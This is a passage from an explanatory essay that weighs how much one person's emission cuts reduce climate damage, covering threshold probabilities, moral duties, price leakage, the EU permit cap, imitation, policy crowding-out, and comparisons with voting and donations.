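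The even spread represents ignorance, so it fails when people know more. If governments' plans will carry emissions well past the whole range, 10 tonnes can only bring the disaster forward by an instant. If emissions will certainly stop before the range begins, 10 tonnes have no chance of being decisive. Either way, as in Richard's T-shirt business, there would be a real threshold, but everyone could see that the total would not end near it.

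Better science can also raise the chance that a given tonne is decisive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the threshold lies within a particular band 200 billion tonnes wide. Compared with the even spread, each tonne is then ten times as likely to be decisive if emissions end inside the band, and about half as likely if they end outside it. The chance depends on how probable it is that the threshold lies exactly where total emissions will stop, and nobody can estimate that with much confidence. Nefsky suggests that we may never know whether the expected harm of a single drive outweighs the pleasure of it.

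### Whether there is a duty to make the sacrifice

Someone could accept that emitting 10 tonnes does $1,850 of damage and still deny a duty to avoid it. Broome derives this position from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever brings about the most well-being. He estimates that paying for projects such as efficient cooking stoves in Africa prevents a tonne of emissions for about $10, so $100 would prevent 10 tonnes and save about 40 hours of life. The same $100 given to a good malaria charity would save more than 5,000 hours. He concludes that utilitarians should give to the charity and cut their own emissions only where doing so costs almost nothing.

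Many people also believe that they should not harm others, even if they do more good elsewhere. Broome regards this as a non-utilitarian reason to bring one's emissions to zero. Sinnott-Armstrong holds that staying at home is morally better than driving for fun and deserves praise, but is not an obligation.

Nefsky thinks that judging duties by expected damage gives the wrong answers. She imagines Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for pleasure every Sunday and often flies on holiday, and Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat, mostly cycles or takes public transport, and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. Suppose one drive by either woman emits 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which does about $9 of damage at $185 a tonne, and gives her $5 worth of pleasure. If Lavish's drive is wrong because the damage exceeds the pleasure, Green's is wrong too, which Nefsky finds absurd. If the damage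 is too small to make Green's drive wrong, then none of Lavish's Sunday drives is wrong either.

Her solution is an imperfect obligation to keep one's emissions low enough over time, which a single drive need not break. This fits common opinion better than a rule about each trip, but she leaves open how low is low enough. *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* argues that because everyone who emits shares responsibility, each person has a duty to cut their own emissions. Budolfson remains sceptical that morality can always settle such cases. In a paper in a 2024 volume from the Institute for Futures Studies, he argues that morality is sometimes "collectively self-defeating", meaning that people who all follow it can do worse by its own standards than if they had not.

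A person can find a sacrifice worth making without deciding whether it is a duty. Spending $100 to prevent $1,850 of damage to other people is worthwhile for anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than about five and a half cents of their own money. That person is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would pay regardless of what others did. If preventing the same damage cost $1,000, they would be in one again unless they valued a stranger's dollar at more than about 54 cents of their own.

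Voters and governments also often think that one contribution makes no difference, according to a University of Reading blog post, because even a national policy can seem too small to affect the climate. This view is much harder for governments to defend. At $185 a tonne, a country that emits 1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide does about $80 billion of damage a year, and a government's decisions are too large for slack in a supply chain to absorb.

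## What happens to the total when some people cut back

Cutting 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide prevents the estimated $1,850 of damage only if the world's total emissions fall by 10 tonnes. One person's cut may lower the total by less, because other people burn some of the fuel that person didn't buy, or by more, if friends and neighbours follow their example.

### Cheaper fuel for everyone else

When some people buy less of a product, its price falls slightly. Producers then make less of it and other buyers buy more. How much of the original cut survives depends on which group responds more strongly. Economists measure the response as an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. If S is the elasticity of supply and D the elasticity of demand (without its minus sign), then

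share of the cut that survives = S / (S + D)

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, S is 0.3 and D is 0.2, so a 1 per cent fall in price cuts production by 0.3 per cent and raises consumption by 0.2 per cent. Some drivers cut their use by 1 million barrels a day, or 1 per cent of the total. The price falls by 2 per cent, so producers pump 0.6 million barrels less and other people burn 0.4 million more. Total use therefore falls by 60 per cent of the drivers' cut.

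The share of the cut that remains depends on the ratio between the elasticities of supply and demand, not their size. Over a few months, a 10 per cent rise in the price of crude oil reduces the world's fuel use by only about 0.2 per cent, and producers may be just as slow to respond. If both elasticities were 0.02, half the cut would still remain, but the price would have to fall by 25 per cent first.

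Researchers have mostly studied the opposite case, in which someone closes a well and the price rises. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, ran 1.53 million simulations using published elasticities and emissions data for 586 oil and gas fields. Closing a well reduced total emissions by about 40 to 50 per cent of what its oil would have emitted, because other producers replaced part of that oil. Emissions fell in nearly 99 per cent of the simulations.

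The saving from closing a well and the saving from drivers buying less oil both depend on the elasticities of supply (S) and demand (D). Closing a well saves D / (S + D) of its output. When drivers leave a barrel unbought, the share saved is S / (S + D), or roughly 50 to 60 per cent. The figure is approximate because some oil takes much more energy to extract and refine than other oil.

In the example above, drivers who give up 1 million barrels reduce the total by 0.6 million, and a government that closes wells producing 1 million barrels reduces it by 0.4 million. If both happen together, the price doesn't move and the total falls by 1 million, since the missing supply and the missing demand are the same barrels. Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, therefore recommends pursuing both policies equally hard. He notes that critics often dismiss limits on drilling because part of the cut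 is offset, but forget that fuel economy standards have the same weakness.

A cut in coal use probably lowers the total more than an equal cut in oil use. In *The Winners and Losers of Climate Policies*, Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay (2025) estimated supply elasticities from how the income of each country's producers changed with world prices. Oil and gas output barely responded to price in Saudi Arabia and Russia, while coal output was far more responsive on average.

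These calculations describe a single period, but oil that nobody burns this year can be burnt later. A cut lasts only if some oil is never extracted, for instance because electric cars have made it unprofitable. Prest also cites the economist Hans-Werner Sinn's warning that producers who expect demand to weaken may pump faster while they can still sell.

For food, the agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk made similar estimates in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011).

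| Product | Fall in production for each unit that buyers give up |
|---|---|
| Eggs | 0.91 |
| Chicken | 0.76 |
| Pork | 0.74 |
| Beef | 0.68 |
| Milk | 0.56 |

The numbers are higher than for oil because farmers can adjust their output more easily. Some people think they are still too low. A contributor to the online discussion *How much does consumption affect production?* argues that the simplest long-run assumption is that farmers produce one fewer chicken for each one not eaten. That assumption is reasonable if farmers can always build or close barns at about the same cost per bird, since the price would then return to its old level. It is less convincing for beef, which needs a lot of land.

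The estimates also treat each product separately. *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?*, another online discussion, points out that this understates the effect of giving up several meats at once. When only chicken gets cheaper, some people switch to it from pork, but they have less reason to if pork gets cheaper too. However, lower demand for chicken could make animal feed cheaper, which would encourage farmers to raise more pigs.

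### Leakage between countries

When a country cuts its fuel use, fuel gets cheaper and people elsewhere can burn more of it, so the country loses part of the benefit to leakage. Factories may also move to countries without a carbon price, which Europe's border charge is meant to discourage. Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay modelled 193 countries and calculated how much a carbon tax of $50 a tonne would reduce the world's emissions.

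| Who adopts the tax | Fall in world emissions |
|---|---|
| China alone | Less than 0.01% |
| South-East Asian countries, with carbon tariffs | 0.6% |
| United States alone | 0.8% |
| European Union, with carbon tariffs | 2.4% |
| All countries | 4% |

The Chinese result is surprising because China is the largest emitter. In the model, emissions from coal fall by 7.6 per cent, but Chinese firms switch to oil and gas, whose emissions rise by about 5 per cent. The European figure is hard to believe because the EU produces only about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so a 2.4 per cent fall in the global total would equal more than a third of the EU's own emissions. The model uses straight-line approximations around today's economy, so its rankings are probably more reliable than its percentages.

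Mehling (2023) contrasts leakage with the spread of low-carbon technology, which lowers emissions abroad as the technology gets cheaper. Drivers who stop using petrol make it slightly cheaper for others, whether they give up driving or buy an electric car, but those who buy an electric car also add to the sales that bring down the cost of batteries. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, cites research suggesting that a company that pays for advanced nuclear power or long-duration storage may reduce emissions more than one that buys only renewable energy, because it helps make a less developed technology affordable.

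### Spending the money saved

People who buy less fuel usually spend the money on something else, which also causes emissions. A litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so if petrol costs €1.70 a litre, buying enough less to cut emissions by a tonne saves about €740. If other spending causes 0.25 kilograms per euro, spending that €740 adds back about 185 kilograms.

The loss is larger for energy that is expensive and fairly clean. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity costs €0.30 and causes 0.2 kilograms of emissions, cutting a tonne of emissions saves €1,500, and spending that money adds back 375 kilograms. The loss is much smaller for beef. At €15 and 40 kilograms of emissions per kilogram of meat, cutting a tonne saves only €375, and spending that adds back about 94 kilograms.

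Efficiency causes a second kind of rebound. A more economical car makes each kilometre cheaper, so its owner may drive further, though this usually cancels only part of the fuel saving. Buying efficient equipment can also reduce other consumption, since someone who pays extra for a heat pump has less money left for flights.

### Cuts under an emissions cap

The EU's carbon market limits the total emissions of power stations, heavy industry and flights within Europe. When a family uses less electricity, a power station burns less gas and needs fewer permits, so it can sell the spare ones to a steelworks. If the number of permits is fixed, the family's saving does not reduce total emissions. Petrol and heating fuel are not yet in this market, so the problem does not apply to driving or a gas boiler.

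The EU has partly changed this with a reserve that began operating in 2019. Under rules adopted in 2018 and revised in 2023, the reserve takes in 24 per cent of unused permits a year when companies hold a large surplus, and the EU cancels whatever the reserve holds above a limit. If a family's saving leaves one extra permit unused, the chance that the reserve has absorbed it is 24 per cent after one year, 56 per cent after three and 75 per cent after five. If the reserve has already reached its limit, absorbed permits are cancelled permanently.

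Cutting back lowers total emissions only while the surplus of permits stays large and nobody else uses the spared permit first. Timing can even reverse the effect. If companies learn today that a coal plant will close in ten years, they expect permits to be plentiful then, so the price falls and they use more permits now. The surplus shrinks, the EU cancels fewer permits, and total emissions may rise.

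A cap is also a political decision, and governments find it easier to tighten the cap when permits are cheap. Lower electricity use helps to make permits cheap, so a family's saving could lead to a lower cap later, but nobody can say by how much. Household cuts may also fail to lower total emissions under a national target, because a government that is sure to meet its target may relax its policy elsewhere if households do more than it expected.

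### Copying the neighbours

People may also cut back because they see others do it. The best evidence comes from solar panels, which are visible from the street and have recorded installation dates. Imitation is still hard to prove, because neighbours have similar incomes, similar roofs and the same salespeople.

The economists Bryan Bollinger and Kenneth Gillingham got around part of this problem in *Peer Effects in the Diffusion of Solar Photovoltaic Panels* (2012). In California, months often passed between a household deciding to buy panels and the panels going up. Neighbours could not copy panels they had not yet seen, so Bollinger and Gillingham tested whether newly finished installations led to new decisions, after allowing for anything else that affected the whole zip code in that quarter. One more installation raised the chance of another adoption in an average zip code by 0.78 percentage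 points.

Marcello Graziano and Gillingham later found a larger effect in Connecticut, in *Spatial patterns of solar photovoltaic system adoption* (2015). Each additional recent installation within half a mile was associated with about 0.44 more new systems in the neighbourhood per quarter. If an effect that large lasted, solar panels would soon cover every roof, so it probably fades quickly or includes some local marketing that the researchers could not observe.

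Setting an example seems to matter most for people who are trying to persuade others. In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a solar campaign in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than organisers who had not. Organisers chose whether to install panels, so those who did may have been more enthusiastic and worked harder. However, survey experiments that varied only whether the organiser had panels found an effect in the same direction.

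If each tonne saved leads other people to save r tonnes by imitation, and their savings have the same effect in turn, an initial saving of one tonne grows to 1/(1 − r) tonnes. That is 1.11 tonnes if r is 0.1 and 1.43 if r is 0.3. For a shorter shower, which nobody sees, r is presumably close to zero. With solar panels, some neighbours who copy may only be buying them a few years earlier than they would have anyway.

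### Whether private action weakens support for policy

Private sacrifice could do more harm than good if it made people feel they had done their part and they then opposed a carbon tax. Seth Werfel tested this with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where the government had asked everyone to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 (*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, 2017). He gave a randomly chosen half of the people in his main survey a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they had taken. They were about 13 per cent less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions (Kubota, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*, 2017).

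The drop was larger among people who had marked more actions, and a checklist with a single very easy action had no effect. Werfel thinks people who felt they had done enough did not want the government to make them do more. But his experiment randomised the checklist, not the energy saving, so it shows the effect of reminding people of their efforts rather than the effect of making those efforts.

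David Hagmann and colleagues found that people who had just read about individual solutions proposed fewer government measures and held individuals more responsible. In similar earlier experiments, 70 per cent of American participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option, compared with 55 per cent when they could also choose to sign households up to green electricity by default. Offering an unrelated measure about pensions did not reduce support for the tax. Telling people how little the green default would achieve removed the effect, which suggests that they had seen the default as a painless substitute for the tax.

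Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (*Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, 2025) randomly assigned 3,895 Americans either to learn which of 21 personal actions saved the most carbon or to do an unrelated task. The first group became more committed to the effective actions, such as taking one less transatlantic flight, though this shift had mostly faded a week later. They also became less committed to collective actions such as voting for pro-climate candidates and joining marches. In New Zealand, Landcare Research asked 1,846 owners of small rural properties about environmental policies, and those who had first read about the importance of individual action were less supportive of climate policy.

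Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, could not reproduce the effect. They randomly assigned people in Iran and Australia to rate mostly individual or mostly government measures. In a second experiment, with over 600 Australians, one group rated only individual energy measures, which should have made a loss of support easier to detect. Support for government policy was about the same in every group. Their samples were much smaller than Werfel's, so they could have missed a small effect.

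*Moderating spillover*, by Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber, reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for policy, and did so only under certain conditions, such as when individuals rather than industry would bear the costs. Ghasemi and colleagues, describing this research, write that the loss of support disappeared and then reversed when people considered how their actions fitted their values.

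Experiments like these measure opinions minutes after a prompt. In *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?*, Ghasemi and colleagues used four annual surveys to follow 2,778 Australians from 2021 to 2024. People who recycled, cycled and ate less meat were also more likely to sign petitions, attend demonstrations and support climate policies. That comparison is weak evidence about cause, since people who worry about the climate would do all of these things.

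The team therefore compared each person with their own average. If private action crowds out politics, someone who did more than usual at home one year should have been less politically active than usual the next. The surveys showed little sign of this, or of the opposite. Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) reports that there was no gradual effect over several years either. Political action and support for policy declined slightly while private action stayed fairly stable. Lyne (2026), in *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either*, reports that the researchers suspect the rising cost of living caused the decline.

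This method removes the effect of stable differences between people, but not of events that change someone's habits and politics together, and a yearly survey would miss a reaction that lasted a few weeks. Still, it is the best evidence about what people do rather than how they answer a prompt. The findings also match those of *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, which combined 77 estimates from 22 studies. Getting people to take one green action slightly raised their intention to take another (by 0.17 standard deviations), but had almost no average effect on their support for policy (−0.01).

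### Changing the behaviour of whole populations

The effect of each person's cut matters less if few people can be persuaded to make one. In *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action on climate change* (2019), Claudia Nisa and colleagues combined trials with more than 3 million observations. They found that information, appeals and comparisons with neighbours changed behaviour by about a tenth of a standard deviation while the interventions lasted, and found no evidence that the change continued afterwards.

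The largest trials sent American households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The economist Hunt Allcott reported in *Social norms and energy conservation* (2011) that the letters cut electricity use by 2 per cent on average, in trials covering about 600,000 homes, including a comparison group that received no letters. Allcott and Todd Rogers later found that if the letters stopped after two years, the saving shrank by only 10 to 20 per cent a year. So some small changes last, but 2 per cent of a household's electricity is far less than the cut needed to limit climate change.

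*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a test of 11 short interventions, suggested by experts, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policy by 2.6 per cent. None of the interventions made people put more effort into a task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

Behaviour seems to change more when policy makes the change easier. Stone's *Individual action or systemic change?* reports an estimate that choices about diet, travel and energy achieve only about 10 per cent of their potential without policy support. EOC's *Policy mixes more likely to succeed in fostering sustainable, climate-friendly behaviour* describes a meta-analysis in which combinations of measures tended to do better than their best component alone, especially when they paired a nudge with a financial measure.

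The largest sudden change in behaviour on record came in 2020, when governments closed borders, schools and offices because of Covid-19. In early April, daily global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 17 per cent lower than the 2019 average, and nearly half of the fall came from road and other surface transport. Over the whole year, emissions fell by a little over 5 per cent, or about 2 billion tonnes. Emissions had made up most of the fall by 2021 and passed their 2019 level in 2022.

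The 2020 Covid lockdowns are a good test of how far emissions fall when nearly everyone drives and flies less at once, because the virus caused them, not a change in attitudes to the climate. About 95 per cent of that year's emissions continued, since power stations, steelworks and home heating kept running. The lockdowns are poor evidence of what people would give up voluntarily, because most had no choice and went back to normal when they could.

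Emissions returned to their old yearly level, but this did not undo the saving, because nobody emitted an extra 2 billion tonnes to make up for 2020. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, the world is about a thousandth of a degree cooler than it would otherwise have been. Oil prices collapsed along with demand, but closed borders kept other people from burning the cheap fuel, and the main exporting countries agreed to cut production by almost 10 million barrels a day. Neither happens in ordinary years when a few million people decide to drive less.

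### One tonne given up, compared with a vote or a donation

The table combines the estimates for three things someone might give up. The third column is based on the spending figures above and the assumption that about 55 per cent of the extra emissions remain after prices respond, as with petrol.

| One tonne given up | Share that survives lower prices or the cap | Loss from spending the money saved | Net cut in tonnes |
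|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Beef | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.63 to 0.95 |
| Electricity in the EU | 0 to 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.55 |

If r is 0.3, imitation could raise the positive figures by up to about 40 per cent. The plausible net saving from each tonne of emissions cut therefore ranges from slightly below zero for electricity under a strict cap to about 1.3 tonnes for beef. For petrol it is probably 0.4 to 0.7 tonnes. At $185 of damage per tonne, saving even half a tonne prevents more than $90 of damage.

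Political action may achieve more, but the best-known figures depend on which voters are counted. *Want to make an impact on climate change?* (Wynes, 2021) describes an analysis of Canada's 2019 election, in which the main parties had very different climate policies. Wynes and his colleagues estimated how much less the country would emit under the winners and divided the saving among people who voted for winning candidates, which came to 34.2 tonnes each. Bloomberg News' *Australia Voted for Climate Action. Here's How Elections Impact Carbon Cuts* gives the figure for all voters as 6.7 tonnes.

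Stanford (2025) cites the same research to claim that one vote could be more than 20 times as effective as skipping a long flight. But 34.2 tonnes is a share of a joint result, and Parfit warned against dividing results this way. The expected effect of one more vote is the chance that it decides the election multiplied by everything at stake. With N voters, that equals the 6.7 tonnes only if the chance is exactly 1 in N.

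The real chance depends on how close the race is. Suppose two parties compete in a single national vote, their policies differ by 6.7 tonnes per voter, and the forecast is typically off by 2 percentage points.

| Forecast share for the greener party | Chance of deciding the result, compared with 1 in N | Expected saving from one more vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 67 tonnes |
| 52% | 6 times | 41 tonnes |
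| 54% | 1.4 times | 9 tonnes |
| 56% | 0.1 times | 0.7 tonnes |

Wynes estimates that a voter in a swing state had, at best, about a one in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote in the 2020 American presidential election. About 158 million people voted, so that is about 16 times 1/N, where N is the number of voters. In a safe state or district, the chance is close to zero. National policies, like private cuts, lose part of their effect to leakage, so the savings in the table are probably too high by a third or more.

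The 2° Investing Initiative's *A Citizen's Footprint*, a study of Britain and Germany, found that cutting consumption had a larger effect per person than voting, although a vote for a party that won a majority could matter more because it shaped policy for the whole country. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *Cool the Planet with Your Vote* puts the saving from the 2025 election at 13.54 tonnes a year for each person who helped elect a pro-climate candidate. This is a campaign group's estimate, and it is another figure reached by dividing a total among individuals.

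Using earlier estimates of what campaigns spend to win a vote, Wynes and his colleagues calculated that donations supporting a proposed carbon charge in Washington State in 2018 would cost about $7 for each tonne avoided, less than half the price of the cheapest carbon offsets they reviewed. But voters rejected the proposal by about 13 percentage points, so a few thousand dollars more would not have changed the result. Wynes advises donors to choose close and little-noticed races between candidates with very different climate policies. By contrast, Amy McGrath raised more than $80 million in 2020 for a Senate race that forecasters gave her a 4 per cent chance of winning.

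No comparable estimate exists for campaigning between elections. Madalina Vlasceanu, the senior researcher on Goldwert's experiment, suspects that all collective actions are far more effective than lifestyle changes, but says nobody has measured this yet.

Private cuts and votes compete only if doing one makes people less likely to do the other. If giving up a tonne of petrol made someone 5 percentage points less likely to vote for the greener party, and each vote saved an expected 6.7 tonnes, the expected loss would be about a third of a tonne, most of what giving up the petrol had saved. In a very close election the loss would be more than 3 tonnes. The Australian surveys found little sign of such an effect from one year to the next.
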